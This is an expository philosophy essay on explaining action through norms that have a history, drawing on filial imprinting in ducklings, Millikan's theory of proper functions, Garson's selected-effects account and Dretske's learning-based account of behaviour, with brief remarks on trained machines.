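# Explaining action by norms with a history, in organisms and in machines

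## Two ways to explain one action

Explanations of what an agent does fall roughly into two groups. Some cite the parts and operations inside the agent that produce the action at the time. Others cite the history that gave the agent its way of acting, such as what it learned or natural selection favoured in its ancestors. Philosophers of biology and of mind have argued for half a century about how the two groups relate. Much of the argument concerns mistakes, such as a heart pumping badly or a person misreading a sign. Many philosophers hold that only a history makes these count as mistakes. The same issue now comes up for machines, because engineers train many of them on examples instead of writing rules for their behaviour.

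A duckling following its mother is a simple case where both groups of explanation are available. Light from the moving mother reaches the duckling's eyes, its visual system signals the forebrain, neurons there respond to her, and further signals drive the legs toward her. Biologists know a good deal about the middle of this chain, mostly from domestic chicks, which form the same kind of attachment. According to McCabe's review *Filial Imprinting* (2026), a small forebrain region called the intermediate and medial mesopallium (IMM) stores information about the object a chick follows. Chicks that lose this region on both sides of the brain before training never form the attachment. In one experiment, researchers stimulated the IMM with electrical pulses, at either 1.5 or 4.5 per second, for a total of five hours. The chicks later approached whichever light flashed at the frequency they had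 received.

This account leaves out the history that explains why the duckling follows this particular bird and why ducklings follow anything. In the first days after hatching, a duckling goes through a sensitive period in which mere exposure to a conspicuous object is enough to make it recognise and approach that object later. Biologists call this process filial imprinting. *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks* credits Douglas Spalding with the original description and the ethologist Konrad Lorenz with making it famous. This duckling saw its mother in those days and imprinted on her. The capacity to imprint has a much longer history. McCabe points out that young birds that can walk soon after hatching avoid the hazards of isolation by staying close to a protective adult. Presumably the ones that imprinted left more descendants than the ones that wandered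 off, and the capacity spread.

Someone could map every neuron in the circuit without learning why ducklings have it, or know its whole evolutionary history without knowing where in the brain to look. Using an evolutionary explanation to account for how a present process works is an error that some philosophers call the phylogeny fallacy. *The Phylogeny Fallacy and Teleosemantics* (Rama, 2024) examines this error in theories of mental content.

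### The boot

Suppose the first conspicuous moving thing a duckling sees is a farmer's rubber boot, and the duckling follows it. This is plausible because visual imprinting can in principle happen with any object, although inborn preferences steer young birds towards things that look or move like animals. Laboratories rely on this flexibility to imprint chicks on artificial objects, usually a rotating red box or a rotating blue cylinder, each lit from inside. Fifteen minutes with either one gives a chick a preference for it that lasts at least two days.

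The local explanation works as well for the boot as for the mother. In both cases, light reaches the chick's eyes, its forebrain responds, and its legs move. Nothing in that explanation identifies following the boot as a mistake. Researchers measure imprinting by a preference score, the percentage of a chick's approach activity in a choice test that goes to the familiar object. A chick that approaches only a familiar red box scores 100. The score measures how strongly the chick is attached to the object, not whether the object is worth following.

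Looking inside the brain does not help either. In *The power of innate*, Cherepov, Tiunova and Anokhin (2022) trained some chicks on a stuffed jungle fowl and others on a red box, then compared the activity of *c-fos*, a gene whose expression goes with changes in neural connections. The chicks approached the fowl more during training, yet *c-fos* expression was higher in the chicks trained on the box, including in the IMM. The two groups' brains do differ, but the difference does not show which group learned correctly. Anyone who took the stronger learning signal as a sign of success would pick the chicks trained on the box.

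The evolutionary explanation does supply the missing judgment of whether the action succeeded or failed. If ducklings imprint because imprinting kept their ancestors near a protecting adult, then a duckling that follows a boot is failing to do what imprinting is for. It can fail in this way without anything in it being broken. Its brain did what any duckling's brain does, but the moving object was not a parent.

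This suggests an error test for explanations of action. An explanation carries a norm if, when the action goes wrong, the explanation itself gives a ground for counting the outcome as wrong, rather than covering good and bad outcomes in the same terms. Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, point out that one can describe a bacterium as failing to climb a sugar gradient, but it makes little sense to describe a planet as failing to follow its orbit. If a planet strays from its calculated path, the error is in the astronomers' work.

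Finding error signals in the brain would not make a purely local explanation sufficient. Suppose some neurons fire whenever the object ahead fails to match the remembered mother. Their firing is one more operation in the chain, and calling it an error signal already assumes that the duckling should be achieving a match. The signal can also misfire, so we would still have to explain what makes its firing correct or incorrect.

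### What a norm is

A norm here is a non-arbitrary standard by which an activity can succeed or fail, or be correct or mistaken. An observer can judge a duckling by any standard, such as walking in straight lines, but the standard is arbitrary unless something about the duckling makes it apply. An instituted norm is in force because of something that happened. The candidate sources are natural selection, individual learning, a system's continued maintenance of itself, and social practice. A historical explanation accounts for a trait or an action by the past process that established it and its norm. A local explanation accounts for it by the parts and operations that produce it at the time.

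"Agent" is harder to define. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, find no consensus on the threshold at which a system that merely organises itself or pursues a goal becomes an agent. Barandiaran and Egbert favour a demanding definition, in which an agent is an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its exchanges with its environment by norms that its own conditions of survival establish. This definition assumes one theory of norms. A looser definition, which assumes less about norms, is that an agent is a system that acts on its surroundings in ways that can succeed or fail. Ducklings and bacteria are agents by this definition, but planets are not. Whether a machine is an agent in its own right depends on whose standards it succeeds or fails by.

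Norms differ from regularities, though the two are easy to confuse. If every duckling on a farm imprinted on boots, following boots would be usual there, but every duckling would still be failing. The French philosopher of medicine Georges Canguilhem made a similar point about disease. According to Barandiaran and Egbert, he denied that deviation from a population's average is the right starting point for defining what is pathological.

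Likewise, an action can be predictable and still violate a norm. A farmer who knows what a duckling saw in its first days can correctly predict that it will follow the boot, even though following the boot is a mistake. A prediction can also succeed without explaining the event it predicts. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on mechanistic explanation uses the standard example of a falling barometer, which lets one predict a storm but is no part of why the storm arrives.

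Norms of this kind are also not moral rules. Nobody blames the duckling, and a tick that finds a host succeeds by the tick's standard even if the host is harmed. David Hume argued that statements about what is the case never entail a statement about what ought to be, and facts about ancestors concern only what was the case. "Following the mother is what imprinting is for" is a much weaker claim than a moral "ought", so there is less to derive. Whether even this claim follows from facts about the past is one of the main points in dispute.

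### How the standard classifications divide things up

In *The spine problem*, Malanowski and Craver (2014) ask why neurons have dendritic spines, the tiny protrusions on nerve cells, and distinguish three kinds of causal explanation. In an etiological explanation, we look back to earlier causes, as when we explain a fire by a tipped lantern. In a constitutive explanation, we look down to a thing's parts and their organisation. In a contextual explanation, we look up to the larger system in which the thing plays a role. We can explain the duckling's following etiologically by its imprinting on the mother, constitutively by the working of the IMM, and contextually by the part that following plays in keeping a brood together.

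Contextual explanation fails the error test, even though it assigns functions and so seems well suited to norms. On Malanowski and Craver's analysis, a part has a function if it makes a difference to some behaviour of the larger system that investigators already regard as important. The investigators' view of what is important is the only limit on which behaviour counts, so they can ask in just the same way what dendritic spines contribute to the mechanisms behind Down's syndrome.

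Robert Cummins, whose work in the 1970s underlies this style of analysis, accepted the consequence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised February 2026) illustrates it with a heart that has a hole in its septum. Such a heart may not circulate enough blood to sustain life, and on Cummins's view it then lacks that function, rather than having the function and failing to perform it. Other critics, including Paul Davies and Arno Wouters, have argued that malfunction is not an important notion in how biologists assign functions. They may be right about much of physiology. The error test would still be a way of sorting explanations, but we could not assume that every explanation containing the word "function" passes it. Theories of mind have a stronger need for the notion of malfunction, because a state that could not be mistaken would hardly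 count as a belief.

Students of animal behaviour use a different scheme. The biologist Ernst Mayr separated proximate questions, about how structures and mechanisms work, from evolutionary ones, about why organisms are as they are. In 1963 the ethologist Niko Tinbergen expanded this into four questions, which he called causation, ontogeny, evolution and survival value. *Tinbergen's four questions* (Nesse, 2018) arranges them in a two-by-two table, with two proximate and two evolutionary questions. Tinbergen's central point was that the four complement one another. People who seem to disagree about a trait are often answering different questions about it. *Through Time and Across Traits*, a paper on explanations of human evolution, describes the scheme as still the standard analytical tool in evolutionary anthropology and behavioural ecology. Here is the scheme applied to the duckling, with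 the error test added.

| Tinbergen's question | Mayr's class | Answer for the duckling | Does the answer carry a norm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causation | Proximate | Sight of the mother, activity in the forebrain, movement of the legs | No |
| Ontogeny (development of the individual) | Proximate | Exposure to the mother in the sensitive period | Only if learning can set a standard |
| Evolution (ancestry of the trait) | Evolutionary | Descent from birds that already imprinted | Not by itself |
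| Survival value | Evolutionary | Following keeps the young near a protecting adult | Yes, if this is why the capacity exists now |

The distinction between historical and local explanation does not match Mayr's distinction between ultimate and proximate causes. Mayr counts ontogeny as proximate, but it is a history and might institute norms of its own. If it does, a duckling that imprinted on a boot and follows it is right by the standard of what it learned, but wrong by the standard of what helped its ancestors survive. A duckling that imprinted on its mother but runs after a boot at dusk is wrong by both standards.

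### Past causes that set no norm

The distinction is narrower than the one between past and present causes, because some past causes set no standard for success or failure. A tipped lantern is a past cause of a fire, but a fire that goes out has not failed at anything. Likewise, a duckling's exposure to a boot explains why it follows the boot but, taken alone, gives no reason to call this a mistake. Ancestry may not set a standard either. Vertebrates have a blind spot because of how their eyes first evolved, but leaving a gap in the visual field is not part of what eyes are for.

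Being useful is not enough to give a trait a function either. Noses support glasses, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as an example of what an account of function should exclude. Most accounts aim to separate real functions from such accidental uses, to leave room for malfunction, and to make functions explain something. A historical explanation that involves a norm must therefore identify something in the past that made one outcome, such as staying near a parent, the reason the trait or habit is there. In Ruth Millikan's account of proper functions, this is what earlier items of the same kind did, while in Fred Dretske's account of structuring causes, it is what shaped the individual.

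Barandiaran and Egbert doubt that norms need a history. They argue that a living system's present organisation determines its norms, because the system must keep meeting certain conditions to continue existing. They also reverse the usual explanation by arguing that selection favoured a trait because it already served a norm, so selection cannot have created the norm. If they are right, the error test still sorts explanations, but some that pass it will refer to nothing earlier than the organism's own ongoing self-maintenance.

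One question is what can institute a norm, and how a norm with that origin bears on the mechanism that produces the behaviour. The other is whether a machine can be subject to a norm of its own. Barandiaran and Egbert observed in 2013 that the norms for artificial systems had always come from a designer, a user or an observer. The same coffee machine can count as broken for one purpose and fine for another. López-Díaz and Gershenson draw a similar contrast between a thermostat, whose function someone assigns, and an organism, whose parts help to maintain the system that keeps them working, though they deny that this alone separates every organism from every possible machine. The contrast is harder to apply to a trained machine because, like the duckling, it has a past in which some of its responses fared better than others, and that past shaped what it does now.

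## Norms set by natural selection

Philosophers have worked out natural selection in more detail than any other possible source of norms. They started from a 1973 analysis by the American philosopher Larry Wright, which does not mention selection. Wright proposed that to state a thing's function is to say why it is there. In his formula, the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X's being there.

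Hearts pump blood and make a thumping sound. Only the pumping helps to explain why animals have hearts, so only pumping is a function of the heart. The same reasoning applies to tools, since a can opener is in the drawer because it opens cans.

Christopher Boorse pointed out in 1976 that Wright's analysis also covers accidents. In his example, a scientist runs a rubber hose from a supply of chlorine to a laser, and the hose springs a leak. The gas knocks the scientist unconscious before they can mend the hose. The leak is still there because it disabled the one person who would have closed it, and the disabling is a result of the leak. Both of Wright's conditions hold, yet nobody would say that the leak's function is to disable scientists. The leak would not have failed at anything if the gas had drifted out of a window.

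Taken literally, the formula also excludes cases it should include, such as a heart too diseased to pump, which cannot be there because it pumps. Reading "because it does Z" as "because things like it did Z in the past" would fix this, but Wright rejected that reading. Millikan (1989, *In Defense of Proper Functions*) objects that he never explained how a truth about what hearts do now could cause hearts to be here now, and she puts the past tense into the definition.

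### Millikan's definition

A proper function, in Millikan's sense, is what earlier items of a kind did that helps to explain why items of that kind exist now. Her full definition takes up two chapters of her 1984 book *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*. In the short version of 1989, an item has F as a proper function, roughly, if it meets three conditions:

- It is a reproduction of earlier items, for example a copy or a copy of a copy.
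- Those earlier items actually performed F, in part because they had the properties that the copying passed on.
- It exists because they performed F, where "because" refers to causes in the past.

A duckling's imprinting mechanism meets all three conditions. The duckling inherited it from its parents. The way the mechanism was built enabled it to keep the duckling's ancestors near a protecting adult. If it had not done so, this duckling would probably never have hatched. Boorse's leak fails the first condition because it is not a copy of earlier leaks.

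Millikan (2021) explains in *Biofunctions* that these conditions are still too broad, because they fit each stage of any cycle. For example, rain fills lakes, the lakes evaporate into clouds, and the clouds bring more rain, so past rain helps to explain present rain. She therefore adds that the lineage must have survived because of a correlation between the trait and its effect. A correlation requires contrasting cases, so some ducklings must have lacked the trait, or had a worse version of it, and left fewer descendants. This condition excludes rain, which had no such competitors.

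A thing can also have a proper function because it is the product of something that has one. These derived functions, discussed below, allow an old history to set a new norm.

Millikan wants a definition of proper function that covers words, customs, tools and intentions as well as biological traits. Other philosophers keep closer to biology. Karen Neander, whom Buller quotes, defines an item's proper function as what items of its type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors and caused the underlying genotype to be selected. Inclusive fitness is roughly the success of an organism's genes, including copies in relatives.

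One objection to Millikan's definition of function is that William Harvey discovered the function of the heart in the seventeenth century without knowing about natural selection. Millikan replies that this would count against her only if she were describing what people have in mind when they use the word "function". She compares her definition to the statement that water is H₂O, which people who had never heard of hydrogen could not have given. The reply seems fair, but it means that her definition must be justified by what it explains, which is mostly how things can fail to perform their functions.

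### Functions that an item cannot perform

A deaf ear still has the function of enabling hearing because it is a copy of earlier ears that did enable hearing, and damage to it does not change what those ears did. Likewise, a child's mispronounced word keeps the function of the word the child was copying.

An item can also have nothing wrong with it and still rarely perform its function. Millikan's example is the rumoured capacity of human babies to go into a kind of instant hibernation when they fall into very cold water, which very few babies ever need. Saving babies from cold water is the function of this capacity if it saved enough of them to spread the relevant genes. If the capacity is only a by-product of something else, it has no function, even when it saves a life.

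Cummins's account gives different results, as in the case of the heart with a hole in its septum. Cummins (1975) argues in *Functional Analysis* that we ascribe functions when we explain a system's complicated capacity by the simpler capacities of its parts. Each worker's function on an assembly line, for example, is whatever we cite the worker as doing when we explain how the line makes its product. A part has a function relative to an analysis of some capacity of the system if the part can do the thing in question and the analysis correctly appeals to that ability. The function is thus the part's present contribution to what the system can do.

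Cummins also denied that functions explain why natural things are there. The upright part of a sundial is there because someone wanted its shadow to show the time. Nobody installed hearts in vertebrates, so in his view what hearts do is causally irrelevant to their presence. Millikan thinks this is a mistake. If selection favoured a trait for its effect, the effect must have determined whether some ancestors survived or reproduced, so it is among the causes of the descendants and their traits. Genes also explain the trait, but this is no objection, because nothing has only one cause.

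She thinks the two accounts are compatible, since one explains how a system works and the other why its parts exist. But she argues that biologists need to add something to Cummins's account before they can use it. A washing machine can wash clothes, rattle the dishes in a cupboard and warm a room. An analyst must choose which of these to explain, and which inputs and surroundings to allow. Nothing in the machine itself determines these choices, and the same is true of an organism such as an elephant. For organisms, the sensible choice is to look at how the members of the species that survived and reproduced managed to do so, which makes the analysis depend on the species' history.

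Millikan has two answers to the claim, which a defender of present capacities might make, that a diseased heart counts as a heart because typical hearts pump. First, typical performance is not always successful, since it is quite possible that most mating displays attract no mate. Second, resemblance is a poor guide to what belongs to a type. Driftwood may look very like an oar without being a defective oar, and a can opener built on an entirely new principle may still be a can opener even if it resembles no earlier one and fails to open anything. Her argument is strong wherever we already accept that an item is defective, but it has less force against someone who thinks that physiology can do without the idea of a defect.

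Her own view has a cost. An exact duplicate of an animal, formed by accident, would have no proper functions, and Millikan accepts this.

### Normal explanation

We can know what an item's function is without knowing how the item performs it. Millikan calls an account of how items of a kind performed their function when they succeeded, including the conditions they relied on, a Normal explanation, with a capital N. Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* describes how Millikan constructs one. She starts with the structure of the items, adds the conditions that surrounded them when they succeeded and the laws of nature, and deduces the performance from these. A fuller version also includes how those conditions usually came about.

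For example, a honeybee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and the angle of its dance, relative to gravity or to some feature of the hive, corresponds to the direction of the nectar relative to the sun. One function of the mechanism that produces the dance is to send other workers to the nectar. The Normal explanation starts with the mechanism converting a direction into an angle, then adds historical conditions. Millikan names one, the presence of well-functioning fellow workers, which must convert the angle back into a direction by the same rule. Another is that the nectar was still there when they arrived. It follows from the mechanism and these conditions that the workers reached the food. A fuller version would add that the dancer's own flight had taken it to the nectar.

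Suppose a farmer mows the meadow while the bee is dancing. The bee dances correctly and the others follow correctly, but they find nothing. A description of the bees' nervous systems would be the same as on a day when they found food. With the Normal explanation, we can say that the flight failed and that the fault lies in a missing condition, not in any of the bees. The same is true of the duckling that follows a boot.

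Fertile ground belongs to the Normal explanation of how wild seeds grow into plants because the seeds that left descendants landed on it, even though most seeds land on infertile ground. Normal conditions are therefore not the same as average ones. Millikan gives the example of a mouse called Amos. If "normal" meant the average situation of mice, throwing every other mouse into outer space would change what counts as normal for Amos, and under normal conditions he would mainly be disposed to explode. "Normal" cannot mean the best possible conditions for him either, since those would include a world without cats.

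### Norms instead of laws

In *Explanation in Biopsychology*, Millikan argues that the core of psychology is the study of norms, not a search for laws of behaviour like those of physics. She assumes that beliefs, desires and purposive behaviours are biological function categories, as hearts and limbs are, and asks what sort of science psychology would then be.

Such a science would not consist of predictive laws, because many of the mechanisms it studies usually fail. Predators miss their prey many times for every catch, but a miss does little harm because they get another chance. Where a failure would do more harm, animals often have several devices for the same job. Humans cool down by sweating, widening their capillaries, becoming lethargic and looking for somewhere cooler, and Millikan takes this redundancy as a sign that each device is unreliable. Big fish eat most little fish, but the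 biology of little fish, in her sense, covers only how they escape, not how they get eaten. Similarly, our belief-forming systems may have a function of producing true beliefs even though there is no law that our beliefs are true.

Behaviour is especially liable to fail because part of the process lies outside the animal. An organism can keep its temperature and blood chemistry fairly steady, but it has much less control over whether there is a rabbit behind the bush. Hunting, nest-building and courtship all begin inside the animal, involve things in its surroundings and, when they succeed, bring it food, shelter or offspring. Millikan therefore counts the surroundings as part of what the study of behaviour has to explain. Studying behaviour without the environment would be like studying digestion without food. One could describe every movement of a person's eyes, head and hand as they reach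 for a cup, but could not understand how those movements are coordinated without mentioning the cup.

People predict one another all the time, and Millikan attributes most of their success to knowledge of past regularities rather than to any theory of the mind. We know how people behave in theatres and shops, and we know our friends' habits. When this knowledge gives no guidance, we predict badly, as when friends lose each other in a crowd at a fair and each tries to guess where the other will look.

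Millikan shows that a list of functions does not predict what mechanisms will do, but not that psychologists should stop looking for predictive regularities. She allows that those who work in education or advertising have reason to study average behaviour. She excludes such work from the core of psychology, which is partly a decision about what to call the core. She supports her claim that failure is very common with familiar examples rather than measured failure rates, but a few clear cases are enough to show that a norm can hold for a mechanism that seldom meets it, which is her main point.

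### Reasons and causes

In the second half of *Explanation in Biopsychology*, Millikan argues that reasons cannot be causes "as such". When someone opens an umbrella because she believes it is raining, a state in her brain moves her arm. That state is a belief about rain because of its functions, which depend on history. But having a certain history is not a property that can cause her arm to move, so the state does not move it by virtue of being a belief about rain.

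Millikan gives three reasons to doubt that there are looser laws, on which things with a certain function will perform it if other things are equal. Some items with the function are defective, and many others are rarely in suitable conditions. Items with the same function can also work on different principles and so need different conditions. For example, a bat can catch a silent mosquito in the dark, but a human cannot. A law that covered both would have to be that each will succeed given whatever special circumstances it needs, which is true of anything.

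She proposes instead that citing a reason gives what she calls, following the philosopher Philip Pettit, a "normalizing explanation". Such an explanation presents an event as the proper working of a system with a function, or as a departure from it. For example, the dishes are clean because they have been through the dishwasher, and the outboard motor will not start because its spark plugs are wet. An animal has the wrong coat for the season because its owners kept it indoors, where it could not detect winter properly. We understand a person's action in the same way when we see it as what beliefs and desires are supposed to produce, or as a case of their going wrong.

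These explanations still give information about causes, in two ways. First, when items with the same function share a normal structure, as those of one species may, naming the function points to a physical process that someone could in principle describe. Similarly, "he has genes for brown hair" points to a mechanism that the speaker may know nothing about. Can openers work in too many different ways for this to apply to them. Second, all items with the same function share a type of origin. If a cat purrs because it has an organ for purring, then earlier purrs helped earlier cats survive and so helped bring about this organ and this purr.

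On this view, a reason explains an action partly by placing it in a causal history. Critics have doubted that this is enough, because we usually want a reason to make a difference at the moment of acting.

### New functions from an old history

Selection took place long ago, and much of what animals do concerns things no ancestor ever met. An example is a duckling's memory of its own mother, whom Millikan calls Sabatha. If this is Sabatha's first brood, perhaps nothing before has had the function of enabling a duckling to recognise her.

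Millikan's solution begins with relational functions. An item has a relational function when it is supposed to produce something that stands in a certain relation to something else. A photocopier's function is to produce a sheet that matches whatever someone puts into it. Given a particular page, its function is to produce the pattern on that page, even if no photocopier has ever produced it before. The imprinting mechanism has the relational function of storing the look of whichever bird is the duckling's mother. If Sabatha is the mother, its function is to store Sabatha's look. Millikan calls this more specific function an adapted function.

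The stored memory then has a function of its own, derived from the functions of the mechanism that made it. According to Roloff, the producer must have two functions and perform one by first performing the other. The product acquires the later function, provided that the producer made it in a way that at least approximates the Normal explanation of how the producer performs the earlier one. The imprinting mechanism keeps ducklings near their mothers by first storing what the mothers look like, so the memory has the function of keeping this duckling near Sabatha.

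A product only has to come about in a way that approximates the Normal one. If it had to come about in a fully Normal way, every belief would be true, because false beliefs arise when something in the Normal process is missing. The looser condition lets a false belief still be a belief, as a malformed heart is still a heart. Likewise, if the mechanism's function is to store the mother's look, the duckling's memory of a boot is a defective memory of the mother. The duckling's own experience explains why it has this memory, but the standard the memory falls short of comes from its ancestors.

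Justin Garson and Capraru have both pressed versions of the complaint that Millikan added a second theory to rescue the first. Roloff answers that adapted and derived functions are only redescriptions of a relational function together with its present circumstances. Millikan supports this with the rule that a function should be described in the most general way that explains how the item works. When fruit flies evolve thicker skins under heat stress, the function of the skin is insulation, since it would keep out cold on the same principle. Likewise, the imprinting mechanism does the same thing in every duckling, and only the mother varies.

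Garson has argued that selection cannot account for thoughts about microwave ovens or communism, because these played no part in our evolution. Roloff replies that humans may have an evolved mechanism whose relational function is to form a concept of whatever they have just encountered, so that a person who hears about democracy acquires a concept with the function of gathering information about democracy. If such a mechanism exists, Garson's objection fails. Roloff calls this plausible but offers no evidence for it, and the more open-ended the supposed function is, the harder it is to say what selection favoured the mechanism for.

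### Selection without copying

Millikan's direct proper functions require reproduction. Garson's generalised selected effects theory, which he set out in a 2019 book and defended in a paper with David Papineau, drops this requirement. A thing can also exist because of its effects if they helped it outlast its competitors. During development and learning, the brain keeps some synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and loses others. If it keeps a synapse because of what the synapse does, Garson sees no reason to deny that this is the synapse's function merely because the synapse is not a copy of an earlier one.

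The account again risks counting too many effects as functions. On a beach, hard stones last longer than soft ones because they resist the waves, but resisting waves is not the function of their hardness. Garson therefore requires a population whose members affect one another's chances of lasting. This excludes the stones, because the survival of one makes little difference to the others. It also excludes Boorse's leak, which has no competitors. The restriction is well motivated, but someone has to show that synapses form such a population, and Roloff expects this to be the hardest part of the case.

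Garson and Papineau argue that only the generalised theory can handle drug use. Normally a rewarding outcome triggers the release of dopamine, which strengthens the synapses behind the behaviour that produced it. Nicotine, alcohol and amphetamines trigger the release without any such reward. On the generalised theory, the strengthened synapses acquire the function of leading the person to the drug. Garson and Papineau deny that this could be a derived function, because the conditioning system is not working in its normal way. Roloff replies that the system does not have to be working normally. Dopamine still strengthens the synapses as usual, and only the source of the dopamine is abnormal, so Roloff considers the process close enough to a Normal one for the synapses to have derived functions.

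Even if Roloff is right, the two theories may assign different functions. A derived function comes from what the conditioning system is for, which is presumably to lead the animal to things that are good for it. A smoker who finds a cigarette fails by that standard but succeeds by Garson's. Roloff does not take the argument to refute Garson's functions, and one behaviour could be subject to both norms.

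An advantage of copying over mere persistence is that it can give a function to a part that has never performed it. A heart that never beats has the function of pumping because it is a copy of hearts that pumped. On Garson's account, a synapse that has never done anything useful has no such function, however closely it resembles its neighbours, because it has not yet lasted through any selection itself. Millikan's theory can count the synapse as defective from the start if the mechanism that made it has the right history.

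Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) widens the range of histories further. Shea asks what stabilises a system's tendency to produce an outcome, and allows three processes: natural selection, learning from feedback, and the outcome's contribution to the survival of the individual organism. Only natural selection requires a population of competitors. The third process needs some limit, since Boorse's leak also survives because of its effects, and Shea confines it to organisms. Justifying that limit would require an account of what is special about the way organisms maintain themselves.

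Shea adds that the system must produce the outcome robustly, from a range of inputs and in a range of conditions, unlike a leak that disables someone once. This requirement excludes some ordinary biological functions. The hardness of a snail's shell protects the snail, for example, but the shell does not adjust anything to do so. Shea can accept this exclusion because he wants to identify only the functions that matter for explaining mental representation.

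The choice between these theories matters most when an animal learns. On Millikan's view, a learned habit gets its norm from an evolved capacity for learning. Garson and Shea also allow the individual's own history of success and failure to set the norm.

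## Norms set by an individual's learning

Rats have no inborn tendency to press a lever when a light comes on, and presumably no wild rat ever left more descendants by doing so. A laboratory rat does it because pressing the lever while the light was on has brought it food before. In his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, the American philosopher Fred Dretske argued that a history of this kind can give an animal's internal states meaning and make its behaviour a genuine action.

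Dretske worried that neuroscience might leave a person's reasons with nothing to explain. Suppose Fred walks to the kitchen because he wants a drink and believes there is beer in the fridge. His legs move because nerve impulses make his muscles contract, and neuroscientists could in principle trace those impulses back through his brain. As Lockery and Stich explain in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (1989), Dretske's answer is that the belief and the impulses explain different things. He takes a piece of behaviour to be a process in which an internal state causes a movement, so if someone else lifts a rat's paw, the paw's movement is not part of the rat's behaviour. We can ask what started a piece of behaviour, and we can also ask why the internal state causes that movement rather than another.

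### Triggering and structuring causes

*Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (Ludwig, 1993) illustrates the two questions with a thermostat that turns on a heater when the temperature falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The fall in temperature is the triggering cause, the event that starts the process. The thermostat turns on a heater rather than, say, a washing machine because someone had connected it to the heater. Making that connection was the structuring cause, which set up the system so that this trigger has this effect.

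The difference is easier to see when the connection is strange. Lockery and Stich imagine visiting a friend whose garage door opens by itself as the day gets warmer. We could learn exactly how the heat bends a metal strip in the thermostat, how the strip closes a circuit and how current reaches the motor, and still want to know why anyone had connected a thermostat to a garage door. The friend may have done it to cool the house, to let the dog out or as a joke.

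In discussions of structuring causes, "structuring cause," like "wiring," can mean either an arrangement or the work that produced it. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, Dretske (2004) gives the example of a computer, where moving the mouse triggers the cursor to move, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. The hardware is present when the cursor moves, so a local explanation could include it. Ludwig instead identifies the structuring cause with the earlier act of connecting the parts, and a structuring explanation is historical only on this reading.

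Like other past causes, a structuring cause need not set a norm. In an ordinary thermostat, an engineer connects the metal strip to the heater because the strip's curvature varies with the temperature. This sets a standard, but the standard comes from the engineer's purposes. Dretske wanted a case in which an internal state gains control of a movement because of what it is a sign of, without anyone intending this, and he found it in learning from reward.

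### Dretske's three conditions

Dretske's basic notion is indication. An unusually wide fifth ring in a tree trunk indicates that the tree grew vigorously in its fifth year. In Ludwig's statement of the definition, one thing indicates another only if, given certain fixed background conditions, the probability of the second given the first is one. Indication therefore cannot be mistaken, because a ring that did not go with vigorous growth would not indicate it. Dretske uses function to explain how representations can be mistaken. A state represents something when it has the function of indicating it, and it can fail to perform that function.

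An animal's state can acquire such a function through learning, and Dretske thinks the same process makes the resulting behaviour an action. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out three conditions that a system's behaviour must meet:

1. An internal state of the system correlates with a feature of its surroundings.
2. The system learns to produce the behaviour when it is in that state.
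3. It learns this partly because of the correlation.

Butlin's example is a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird meets the first condition if its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. At first this state has no special influence on pecking. While exploring, the bird happens to peck at some pellets and finds them palatable, which connects the visual state to pecking. Eventually the bird eats red pellets selectively, which meets the second condition. It meets the third because the visual state correlated with the presence of the pellets. If the state had occurred at random, pecking while in it would usually have brought the bird nothing, and the connection would probably not have formed.

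Once the state controls pecking for this reason, Dretske says that it has the function of indicating red pellets, and that the bird in a simple sense believes there are red pellets in front of it. Suppose someone drops a red glass bead into the cage. The bead puts the bird's visual system into the same state, and the bird pecks at it. A local explanation would be the same as for a pellet. The learning history lets us call this peck a mistake, because the state came to control pecking because it was correlated with pellets, and this time there is no pellet. The explanation based on learning therefore passes the error test.

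Desires come from the same process. According to Ludwig, Dretske identifies a basic desire for a result with the tendency to form a connection when a movement produces that result. The bird wants palatable food in the sense that getting it strengthens the connection that led to the pecking.

A standard that comes from learning applies to what the animal does afterwards, not to whether it learned the right thing. If the pellets taste good but are slowly poisoning the bird, it still makes no mistake, by the standard of what it learned, when it identifies one as the familiar kind of food. The mistake lies in its sense of taste, if that evolved to steer birds towards things that are good for them. Imprinting is an awkward case for Dretske. It seems to meet the three conditions, which do not mention reward, but it needs only exposure, so it is hard to say what earlier success the duckling is repeating.

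### Conditioning in a sea slug

Lockery and Stich asked whether nervous systems contain anything like the states and connections that Dretske's theory needs. In 1989 the clearest evidence came from *Aplysia*, a sea slug that withdraws its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. More than twenty sensory neurons each respond to touch in a particular region of the siphon, and they connect directly to the motor neurons that withdraw the gill. Experimenters paired activity in one of these sensory neurons with a shock to the animal's tail. Afterwards that neuron produced a stronger withdrawal, but another whose activity had not been paired with the shock did not. Later experiments located the change at the synapse between the sensory and motor neurons.

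The slug undergoes classical conditioning, in which the shock comes whatever the animal does. The rat and the bird undergo operant conditioning, in which the reward depends on their behaviour. Lockery and Stich think Dretske's account fits both, because in each case the state that gains control is the one that indicates the relevant feature of the surroundings. Training strengthened a connection the slug already had rather than creating a new one. This does not affect Dretske's account, which requires only that what the neuron indicates explains why this connection grew stronger and its neighbour did not.

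The experiments support Dretske's account of how learning works, but they suggest that his conditions for action are easy to meet. A sea slug drawing in its gill seems to meet them, though few people would say that thought governs this behaviour. Butlin argues that some image classifiers meet them too, and proposes a further condition.

### Why learning and not evolution

A thermostat has an internal state that correlates with the temperature, and this state turns on the heater. But the thermostat never learned to do this, so Dretske does not count it as an agent. The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, must also have some internal state that correlates with the season and causes the change, but Dretske excludes it for the same reason.

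Botanists say that the gilia changes colour to attract pollinators. *Normativity without Artifice* (Bauer, 2007) quotes Dretske's objection that the plants would change colour even if no pollinators came. Dretske writes that in an agent "the thinking must explain the doing". The objection is incomplete. An individual gilia would change colour regardless, but its ancestors might never have evolved the change if it had not attracted pollinators. A trained bird would also go on pecking at red pellets for a while after someone made them bitter. But repeated bad experiences would eventually change the bird's behaviour, whereas the plant learns nothing from a lack of pollinators.

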